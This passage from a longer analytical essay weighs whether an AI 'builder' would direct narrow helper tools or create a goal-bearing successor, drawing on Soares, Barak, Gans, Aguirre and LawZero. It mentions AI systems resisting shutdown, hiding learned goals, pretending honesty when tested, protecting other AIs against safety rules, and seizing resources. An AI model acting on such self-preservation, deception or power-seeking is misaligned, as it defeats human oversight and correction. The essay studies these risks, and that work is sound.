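How much a builder gains from a helper depends heavily on how long it can work unsupervised. Nate Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense*, argues that the ability to do long tasks brings something like goals with it. A system wants an outcome in this behaviourist sense if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever goes on inside it. Critics had pointed out that language models did not seem to want much. Soares replied that the models were also bad at long tasks, such as large and novel engineering projects, and that the two observations were more or less the same fact.

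Soares reasons that a long project in a complicated world will meet obstacles that nobody foresaw. To finish it, a system must keep returning to its target after each obstacle instead of wandering off towards something else, and an observer would say that it wants the target. Soares adds that this may not be the target its developers trained it for, since goals can misgeneralise, and that developers who then try to switch the system off would be another obstacle.

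*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* offers a little evidence on the first half of this. It reports preliminary results from simple tests of qualities, such as persistence and adaptability, that the researchers expected to underlie success at long tasks. Scores on one adaptability test correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, which tests whether AI systems can fix problems in real software. However, both scores may simply reflect a model's general ability. Adapting to an obstacle within a task also doesn't show that a system has any aim beyond the task.

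More importantly for the builder, the helper itself may not need to want the outcome. Suppose a project has 20 points at which events could go in any of three ways. A plan that covered every possibility in advance would have 3^20 branches, or about 3.5 billion, too many for any helper to usefully write out. But the builder can ask for only the next step, carry it out, report what happened and ask again, which takes just 20 answers. The builder and helper together keep returning to the target, as Soares says they must, but the builder sets that target through the questions. If the builder asks about a different target tomorrow, the helper will work on that one instead.

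Soares's claim can therefore be true of the whole arrangement without being true of any single helper, and a builder with goals of its own has no objection to that. But the arrangement uses the builder's time, because a helper that reports back at every obstacle can do only short jobs, and each handover takes a few minutes. This hardly matters with 20 obstacles. In a project with a new surprise every hour, the builder would spend much of its time answering questions and would be tempted to let one helper run the project.

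A later reviewer of Soares's post thought its main point was obvious and that it ignored the best replies. The reviewer described several ways the danger might not follow. An AI might want to complete a long task but want even more to act with integrity. It might want things in a way that never makes treachery look attractive. Or people might decline to build AIs that complete long tasks on their own. The first two would make a successor safer, but only the last would have builders rely on helpers instead, and the reviewer acknowledged the economic pressure against it.

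### How much of the ability comes from prediction

In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak gives a reason to expect that intelligence and goals can belong to different parts of a system. Barak is much weaker than the strongwoman Olga Liashchuk, but he is stronger than she is when he drives a forklift. Strength can therefore be treated as a property of the person and the machine together, and he proposes treating intelligence the same way. A language model that has learned to continue text is then a forklift for thinking, and the driver, which supplies the goals, can be a person or another AI.

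In the discussion below the post, Barak said that he was not defending the position Gwern attacks. He agreed that people would build agents and that agents would be useful, and he did not claim that tools alone would bring the same economic benefits. He argued that a model's intelligence comes mainly from learning to predict text. He estimated that 99.9 per cent of GPT-3.5's training computation went into this, with a light "adapter" on top to make it a useful chatbot. Training on a fixed dataset can correct a model trillions of times, far more often than is possible for an agent that has to act and then wait for a reward.

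Developers have since put much more into the adapter. OpenAI increased prediction training about a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4, but developers have made little progress in scaling it up since, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. They have turned to large amounts of reinforcement learning instead. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used 3.75 per cent as much computation as its prediction training. Prediction therefore still accounted for more than 96 per cent of the total.

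A small share of the computation can still make a large difference. The industry analysts at SemiAnalysis report that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. If so, all the progress between those models came from the later stages of training. Those stages may use only the last few per cent of the computation in Barak's figures, but they may also determine whether the rest is useful for a hard problem.

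Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, tested how the two stages interact. They trained small language models to predict the moves in human chess games, then to write out lines of play before choosing a move. Finally, they trained the models on chess puzzles using reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 if every move was right and 0 otherwise. Because chess programs can score each move, they could see what each stage had changed.

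Part of the result supports Barak's view. The better a model was at prediction, the better it did after reinforcement learning, and longer prediction training also made each further increase in reinforcement learning more effective. When a model had sixteen attempts at each puzzle, reinforcement learning added little for the larger models, and extra prediction training often helped more. But with a single attempt per puzzle, reinforcement learning brought large gains. For one small model, the best share of computation to use for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 per cent as total computation grew. On hard puzzles, reinforcement learning led the model to choose correct moves it had almost never chosen before, although it also reinforced some wrong ones. Shen and colleagues found similar effects of longer prediction training in a model they trained on mathematics.

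Training helpers only to predict is therefore unlikely to produce the best ones. But the reward in these experiments covered only chess puzzles, so a builder could get the same gains without giving a helper any incentive to affect the rest of the world. General language models are now also trained on tasks that involve running programs, looking things up and changing files, so the builder can be much less sure that they have no such incentive.

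### Chess

If Gwern's intellectual argument is right, general agents should overtake specialised systems as the agents improve. Chess allows a fairly direct comparison. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) built QUEEN, a model with about 4 billion parameters that chooses a move and explains it in words. They compared it with three general models, each allowed to reason at length. Every system played 32 games against chess engines of varying strength and attempted 1,000 tactical puzzles.

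| Model | Estimated rating | Puzzles with no mistake on the first move | Puzzles with no mistake in the whole line | Use of chess concepts, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 2697 | 91.6% | 68.8% | 2.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 | 82.5% | 66.9% | 3.30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 | 81.9% | 65.1% | 3.61 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 | 53.5% | 35.6% | 2.94 |

The ratings use the scale of the website Lichess, where the median grandmaster is rated 2730. QUEEN's lead over Gemini means it would be expected to score about 95 per cent in games between them. The general models explained chess ideas better, but GPT-5.6 Sol judged the explanations and may have favoured its own style.

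QUEEN's strength comes from a narrower system inside it, an unaltered Leela network with 240 million parameters. A small language model takes that network's internal activity as input. When Bhaskar and colleagues gave an early version a written description of the board instead, the share of puzzles in which its first move was sound fell from 73.9 to 9.7 per cent. QUEEN then improved by repeatedly analysing the positions after its own best moves and learning from the combined analysis, while the chess engine Stockfish filtered out mistakes. Its rating rose by 915 points over seven rounds. Gwern expects this kind of self-improvement from agents, and QUEEN did it entirely within chess.

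General models can play without tools or a list of legal moves. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a tournament in which leading general models played this way, with 40 games against each opponent. A model lost the game if it proposed four illegal moves in a row. Gemini 3 Pro Preview won the tournament. The models were about level in the openings, but the weaker ones fell behind from the middle of the game, when they had to plan in unfamiliar positions.

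General models are catching up quickly at chess. Among those that *LLM CHESS* (2025) tested, only o3 could beat the average Chess.com player, who is rated 611. Ten months later, Bhaskar and colleagues measured a rating of 2201 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two ratings come from different websites with different scales, so we can't subtract one from the other, but a beginner and a strong club player are far apart on either scale. General models newer than those tested may have caught up further.

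A general model with access to Stockfish could use it to choose every move and beat any human. The chess skill would then come from the specialised program, and the general model would be in the same position as that program's builder.

### Proteins and weather

Specialised systems have hardly any general-purpose rivals at predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its chemical units. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 came close to the accuracy of laboratory methods for many proteins. Later programs extended the approach. One of them, Boltz-2, released in 2025 by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the company Recursion, also estimates how tightly a drug will bind to a protein. A general model that needs a protein's shape will get the best result by running one of these programs.

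Weather forecasting is similar. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put a machine-learned model into regular service alongside its physics-based one, and reported gains of up to 20 per cent on some measures. The model takes in the state of the atmosphere on a global grid and predicts its state a few hours later. A language model can explain the forecast or use it to decide whether to postpone a delivery, but it gets the forecast from a system of this kind.

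These fields suit a narrow system because the inputs and outputs always take the same form, decades of measurements supply many examples with known answers, and anyone can score a prediction against the outcome. Neither system needs to run its own experiments, since biologists and weather stations have already collected the data. Where those conditions hold, the builder loses little by using a helper with no general knowledge of the world.

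### Mathematics

General models have done much better in mathematics. A year after AlphaProof's olympiad result, OpenAI's general-purpose model solved as many olympiad problems as Harmonic's Lean prover, though under different conditions. OpenAI said that its model worked without tools or internet access, and therefore without the proof checker that the specialised systems rely on.

In research mathematics, the most striking result of 2026 was the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis by Claude, a general model, working with Levent Alpöge. The proof is in Lean, a specialised tool whose kernel checks steps but can't suggest them. OpenAI's model spent most of its time finding its Navier-Stokes solution, and the formal check seems to have come mostly at the end. In both cases the ideas came from a general model, together with a mathematician in Claude's case, and a narrow program checked the result.

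This may be because research mathematics, unlike weather forecasting, involves choosing which definitions to introduce and which intermediate results to aim for, and can draw on a vast literature written in ordinary language. A general model has already learned from that literature, while a specialised prover that learns everything from Lean would have to rediscover much of it.

This weakens premise 4 less than it seems to, because the builder can check a proof without trusting the general model that wrote it. The builder can't check a general model's advice on business strategy that way, and business strategy is also where the builder has the least reason to assume that the model has no goals.

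### Work that helpers would leave undone

A collection of narrow helpers would do worst at tasks whose results nobody can judge until it is too late to correct mistakes. An unusual decision, such as whether to move the factory to another country, has few precedents to learn from and no simulator to practise in. Helpers can forecast river levels and calculate freight costs, but the builder must decide which forecasts matter and how to combine them. A successor with better judgement might decide more wisely.

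Dealings with other agents are also difficult because the other side adapts. Narrow systems can manage this when the rules are fixed. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues note that the AI system Cicero played Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation in ordinary language, at a human level. But a steel supplier can change the subject, bring in a competitor or offer something no one had thought to value. A helper could suggest the next offer at each stage, but the builder would have to notice when the negotiation had become a different one.

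Long projects would get done, but only as fast as the builder can answer questions. The pressure to use an agent is greatest on these projects, because a helper that can overcome obstacles without reporting back saves the most time. Such a helper is also the hardest to distinguish from an agent with goals. The builder can reduce the number of questions by giving standing instructions, such as to choose the cheaper of two suppliers whenever both deliver within a week, but it can do this only for situations it has anticipated.

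The builder also has to choose which questions to give its helpers, and the share of its time this takes varies greatly with the task. It might delegate 99 per cent of the work of running an established paper clip factory, but only half the work of deciding what to build once it has enough paper clips. Helpers that worked a hundred times as fast as the builder would then make the first job about 50 times as fast, and the second only about twice as fast.

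## What the choice looks like for an AI and for people

In the earlier example, helpers secure 0.6 of what the builder wants, and a successor secures all of it if it shares the builder's goals and nothing if it doesn't. The builder prefers helpers unless q, the chance of shared goals, exceeds 0.6. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for a real system.

A rival can change the builder's choice. Suppose a more capable AI has a 50 per cent chance of overtaking a builder that relies on helpers, and the builder loses everything if that happens. The value of helpers is then 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the builder prefers a successor whenever q exceeds 0.3. If q is 0.4, it chooses helpers when alone and a successor when it has a rival.

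The assumption that matters most is that a successor would stop the rival from winning. Let r be the chance that the rival overtakes a builder with helpers, and s the chance that it overtakes a builder with a successor. Making the successor pays when

q × (1 − s) > 0.6 × (1 − r).

If r is 0.5, the threshold is 0.3 when s is 0 and 0.375 when s is 0.2. If s is also 0.5, the threshold goes back to 0.6, and the rival gives the builder no reason to prefer a successor. The value of s could easily be that high, because the rival may make a successor too, and training one takes time and computers that the builder could have used to defend itself.

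### Helpers first, a successor later

The builder can also use helpers now and make a successor later. One reply to Salib was that small, safe improvements could teach an AI how to make deeper ones safely. Suppose the builder has its helpers study how training produces learned goals, and their research raises q from 0.4 to 0.9. Helpers are the better choice before the research, at 0.6 against 0.4, but the successor is better afterwards, at 0.9 against 0.6, so using helpers only delays the successor.

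Another reply to Salib suggested how an AI might do the research. It could make copies of itself for particular tasks, prevent them from making further copies, and delete them before their goals could drift far. It could also test changes on the copies and look for signs that their values had shifted. The copies would be agents, so they would carry some of the risk that helpers avoid, but the original AI could keep them confined while it studied them.

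Waiting still makes sense under moderate competition. If there is a 50 per cent chance that a rival overtakes the builder during the research, the staged plan is worth 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, slightly more than the 0.4 from making a successor at once. The builder should skip the research only if the chance of being overtaken exceeds about 56 per cent.

However, the builder cannot observe q, so research may raise the builder's confidence without raising q. If the builder believes q is 0.9 when it is actually 0.5, the builder gives up helpers worth 0.6 for a gamble worth 0.5. A helper with a hidden learned goal could do particular damage by recommending a training method that gives the successor the same goal.

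People who use AI to design AI run the same risk. In his interview with Wiblin, Bengio asked companies not to let untrusted systems design the next generation, and called the practice the "most crazy, dangerous bet" now under way. Current systems can often tell when they are being tested, so one that seems honest may be pretending.

### An economic model of the builder's choice

Joshua Gans, the economist whose model Salib mentioned in a footnote, reached a result that favours helpers. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), he imagines a "jungle" economy in which anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. A paper clip AI starts with no strength and can improve only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals. Gans considers a research specialist, which finds ways to make paper clips from more materials, and a power specialist, which gets better at seizing resources.

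The paper clip AI faces a control problem if a specialist has different interests, wants more resources than the paper clip AI can protect, and becomes the stronger of the two. A power specialist meets all three conditions. It would take the paper clip AI's resources and use them to gain more power, so no paper clips would get made. The paper clip AI therefore leaves it switched off. It switches on research specialists because they can't seize resources and the paper clip AI can withhold resources from them. A research specialist won't switch on a power specialist either, since it would face the same danger.

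Gans concludes that the paper clip AI would have to get its materials by trade, and so couldn't make people worse off. This conclusion depends on research being separate from power, but research often produces power. Someone who learns to design faster chips or find flaws in software has learned something useful for taking resources. The model also has only one AI that could start the process, so it faces no pressure from rivals, and its power specialist is certain to turn on its maker. In the terms used above, r and q are both zero, so a builder would choose helpers even if they secured very little.

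Gans considers two possible exceptions to his result. First, the paper clip AI could give the power specialist the goal of gathering resources and handing them over, but Gans argues that the specialist could never be quite sure its work was finished, so it would resist being switched off and keep resources in reserve. The second exception is more serious. An AI that could rewrite itself and still commit to its original goals could acquire power directly, without a specialist that might turn on it. Gans leaves open whether any AI could do this.

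He also describes an argument by Bostrom about an AI that wants exactly one million paper clips. It might use ever more resources to recount them, because it could never completely rule out a mistake. But that possibility gives it little reason to build a successor. If helpers already secure 0.99 of what it wants, a successor would be worth the risk only if q exceeded 0.99. A limited goal can therefore make an AI very cautious about building a successor, though it may not make the AI harmless to others.

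### Whether the same answer holds for people

In Salib's argument, an AI and a human are in the same position when they consider making something smarter than themselves. If helpers are enough for an AI, then tools should be enough for people, and people have less need for agents. If helpers are not enough, an AI that is afraid to make a successor stays weak, so its fear restrains it more.

There is a drawback for people whether or not narrow helpers are enough. If they are enough, an AI can become very capable without taking the risk of building a successor, which was supposed to hold it back. If they are not, people will want agents for the work that helpers leave undone, and a builder will gamble on a successor at worse odds.

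The inference from AIs to people also fails where they differ in how they direct helpers. An AI may think much faster, so helpers could be enough for it and still leave people far behind. Suppose a project takes 1,000 questions, each of which depends on the previous answer, and a helper answers each in 10 seconds. A person needs ten minutes to read an answer and write the next question, while an AI that thinks a hundred times as fast needs 6 seconds. The person finishes after about 169 hours, or a month of full-time work, and the AI after less than four and a half hours. Doubling the helper's speed would then save the AI nearly a third of its time and the person less than 1 per cent. The AI can also run many such projects at once if it has enough computers and can keep any copies of itself loyal.

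People who choose tools over agents hope to avoid having a capable AI with its own goals. When an AI chooses to direct narrow helpers rather than build a successor, such an AI already exists, and the helpers strengthen it.

Finally, q may differ. One reply to Salib was that an AI with a simple goal, such as making paper clips, could pass its goal to a successor more easily than an AI with humane goals could. If so, Salib's argument would restrain the safest AIs most. Another participant doubted that simplicity helps much, given how hard it is to hand over any goal reliably. The metal-bending AI example supports this doubt, because its successor learned to value casting despite a simple objective function.

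For people, then, the case for tools has to be made separately, from what people want and how fast they need it.

### Aguirre's case for tool AI

In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), Anthony Aguirre, who heads the non-profit Future of Life Institute, argues that people should prevent the development of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence and build other kinds of AI instead. He describes the alternative in the chapter *Engineering the future*.

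He is concerned about systems that combine autonomy, generality and high capability. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous, a small language model is general, and AlphaGo is highly capable, but none has all three properties. He thinks systems with two of them take major effort to manage, and that nobody should build a system with all three in full. His tools can therefore act by themselves and have goals within a task, so they are a broader group than the builder's helpers. He doesn't claim they are inherently safe, and compares them to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger.

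Like Drexler, Aguirre would combine tools into larger systems that are both general and highly capable. He would keep people closely involved in the important decisions. Where a system acts by itself, he wants a guarantee, meaning a probability for a given failure and a reason to believe it, as engineers already provide for other dangerous technologies. He hopes formal proofs could eventually show, for example, that a person can always shut a system down. Programmers can prove such properties for short programs, but he calls extending this to AI very ambitious.

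Aguirre argues that people "may lose surprisingly little" by stopping there. He says nuclear physics already has physicists, medicine has biologists and chemists who would welcome better tools, and people don't need a million digital geniuses in a server farm when AI can help millions of human ones. This partly answers the point about an AI that directs many projects at once. It is a weaker answer to the concern about speed, and Aguirre accepts that cures for diseases would take longer, which he considers a real drawback.

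How much that drawback matters depends on how long people are willing to wait. A slow director can eventually reach many of the same results as a fast one. Aguirre argues that if some benefits require superintelligence, people can wait until they can build it safely, and almost everyone will still get the rewards. The obvious exceptions are people who die of a curable disease in the meantime. Waiting in this way is the staged option with a very high threshold for q, and it is worthwhile only if nobody else builds a dangerous system first.

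Some supporters of tools also value control for its own sake. *Against Agents as an Approach to Aligned Transformative AI*, a forum post, argues that agents don't seem strictly necessary for transformative AI, and its writer wants humans "to ultimately supply the volition". The Future of Life Institute's *Pro Human AI Declaration* also says that people should choose whether and how to delegate decisions to AI. For someone with this view, even a successor that shares human goals would be worth less than 1, because people would no longer be in charge. If it were worth 0.8, it would need a 75 per cent chance of success to match tools worth 0.6.

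Tools create dangers of their own. A person who wants a chemical weapon now has to find, pay and persuade a team of chemists, but an obedient tool might give anyone the same skill. Aguirre also expects convincing impersonation, lost jobs, and content that companies tailor to hold each person's attention. He thinks decent institutions could probably manage these dangers as long as tools stay about as powerful as the best systems were when he last revised the essay, in March 2025. General models have since begun to prove long-open conjectures, so that condition no longer holds.

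### Competition between human builders

Gwern expected competition to push people from tools to agents, and a company or state that relies on tools has to consider what others will do. Bengio told Wiblin that companies and countries face something like a prisoner's dilemma, in which each makes the rational choice for itself and the result is bad for everyone. Whether they face such a dilemma depends on q.

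Two human builders, A and B, each choose between relying on tools and making a successor. If both rely on tools, each gets 0.6. If only one makes a successor, that builder gets q and the other gets nothing. If both make one, each has an even chance of winning the race, so each gets q/2 on average.

| Choices | A's result if q = 0.4 | A's result if q = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Both use tools | 0.6 | 0.6 |
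| Only A makes a successor | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Only B makes a successor | 0 | 0 |
| Both make successors | 0.2 | 0.35 |

With q at 0.7, A and B are in a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by making a successor whatever the other does, although both would prefer that they both rely on tools. With q at 0.4, each wants a successor only if it expects the other to make one, and can rely on tools if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. Neither then gains by cheating on an agreement to use tools, so the agreement mainly has to reassure each side that the other is keeping it.

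Beliefs can therefore cause a race that the facts would not justify. If the true q is 0.4 but both builders believe it is 0.7, they will race and get 0.2 each. Aguirre tries to change this belief by saying that the United States and China are racing to determine "which nation superintelligence gets first". If he is right that neither could control it, q is close to zero and winning doesn't help. He proposes that the American government instead fund an Apollo-style programme for controllable AI, including provably secure software and security mechanisms built into chips.

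Bengio also wants countries to agree to develop advanced AI safely, not use it to dominate others, and share its benefits. He now considers a dictatorship built on AI even more likely than an accidental loss of control, because he sees a technical way to prevent such a loss. The two-builder table leaves out this risk. People who live under neither A nor B may lose a great deal even if the winner's successor does exactly what the winner wants.

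### LawZero's programme and its costs

LawZero is trying to make a non-agentic system useful while others build agents. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio proposed using his predictor as a guardrail that rejects an agent's harmful actions, as a source of scientific hypotheses, and later as the basis for safe agents. By April 2026 he was justifying the safe agents by demand, telling Wiblin that the world wants agents and that a design offering only an oracle would leave others to meet that demand.

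Companies could keep their agents and use the predictor as a guardrail. In an example from *AI Safety*, an agent proposes to install a software patch, and the predictor forecasts the likely consequences. According to the paper, an ordinary language model would be a poor choice for this role because some models have broken safety rules to protect other AIs. The paper suggests they may have learned to do this by imitating human drives.

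Wiblin objected that if the Scientist AI would be more capable as well as more honest, as Bengio claims, companies should already be investing in it. Bengio answered that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that companies under fierce competition focus on small changes to a method they know. His safety case has since appeared, but it contains no experimental results, so companies still have little evidence of how capable the system would be. Wiblin suggested that a company losing the race might have more reason to gamble on a different method. Bengio found this plausible, but neither named such a company.

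Money is the other difficulty. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reported that LawZero had $30 million and just over a dozen researchers soon after its launch, and quoted Bengio as saying that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. A good guardrail therefore costs more as agents become more capable. By April 2026, LawZero had raised about $35 million, but training a full-scale model from scratch would cost billions.

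LawZero's position improved on 16 September 2026, when it announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars in funding from Canada and Germany (LawZero, 2026). The money will pay for researchers, a Berlin office and LawZero's own computers in Canada. Canada is contributing 150 million Canadian dollars and Germany 100 million euros, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*. This is several times what LawZero had before and should be enough for much larger experiments, but it is still far short of billions. It also makes LawZero depend on two governments, although LawZero chose to be a non-profit partly to insulate itself from government pressure, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*.

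If agents improve faster than LawZero's predictor, it may arrive too late to guard them.

### The planning overhang

Even if people build only tools, somebody may later build an agent that can use them. A *hardware overhang* is a stock of computers that a better program could exploit as soon as somebody wrote it. By analogy, a *planning overhang* is a stock of forecasting and planning tools that any later agent could exploit.

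Without planning tools, the earliest agents might have been poor planners, with no more influence than an ordinary person, and people could have watched them fail and learned from it. But if excellent planning tools already exist, even an agent that plans badly can use them to decide what to do, so it becomes dangerous as soon as it has a goal and access to the tools.

The agent may even gain more from better tools than people do. Suppose people plan at a level of 100, the agent plans at 20, and developers improve a planning tool from 80 to 110. People gain 10, because they already planned better than the old tool, while the agent gains 30, because it would otherwise have used the old tool. Safety research that makes tools more reliable could also benefit the agent more than people, unless it helps people understand or control the agent.

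One response is to ban agents, but those who make the overhang argument doubt that a ban would hold. Some conclude that developers should speed up agents and hold back planning tools, so that agents arrive while they are still weak. That would give up benefits that tools could bring now for the sake of lessons from early agents, which people might ignore. It also assumes that tools come first, but general language models now serve as both tools and agents, so improvements reach both at about the same time. The overhang argument applies better to specialised systems, such as today's protein predictors and theorem provers, because a new agent could use them immediately without having to invent them.

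Bengio and colleagues accept that people could build LawZero's predictor into an agent, which would plan better with honest forecasts than with biased ones. The scaffold around the predictor is meant to refuse dangerous queries, but Bengio accepts that somebody could remove it.

Restricting access would reduce the problem. Aguirre opposes the public release of powerful models because users can remove their safeguards, and the Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements* lists access limits and external guardrails among his later proposals. An agent might still steal a tool or pay someone for the tool's answers. People can also favour tools that help defenders more than attackers. A prover that checks software for flaws leaves a later agent fewer ways to break into computers, whereas a planner that finds the best way to persuade officials gives that agent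 another way to influence them.

An agent that appeared when good tools already existed would not have to build its own helpers. It would have less reason to risk making a successor, but it would be far more capable from the start.
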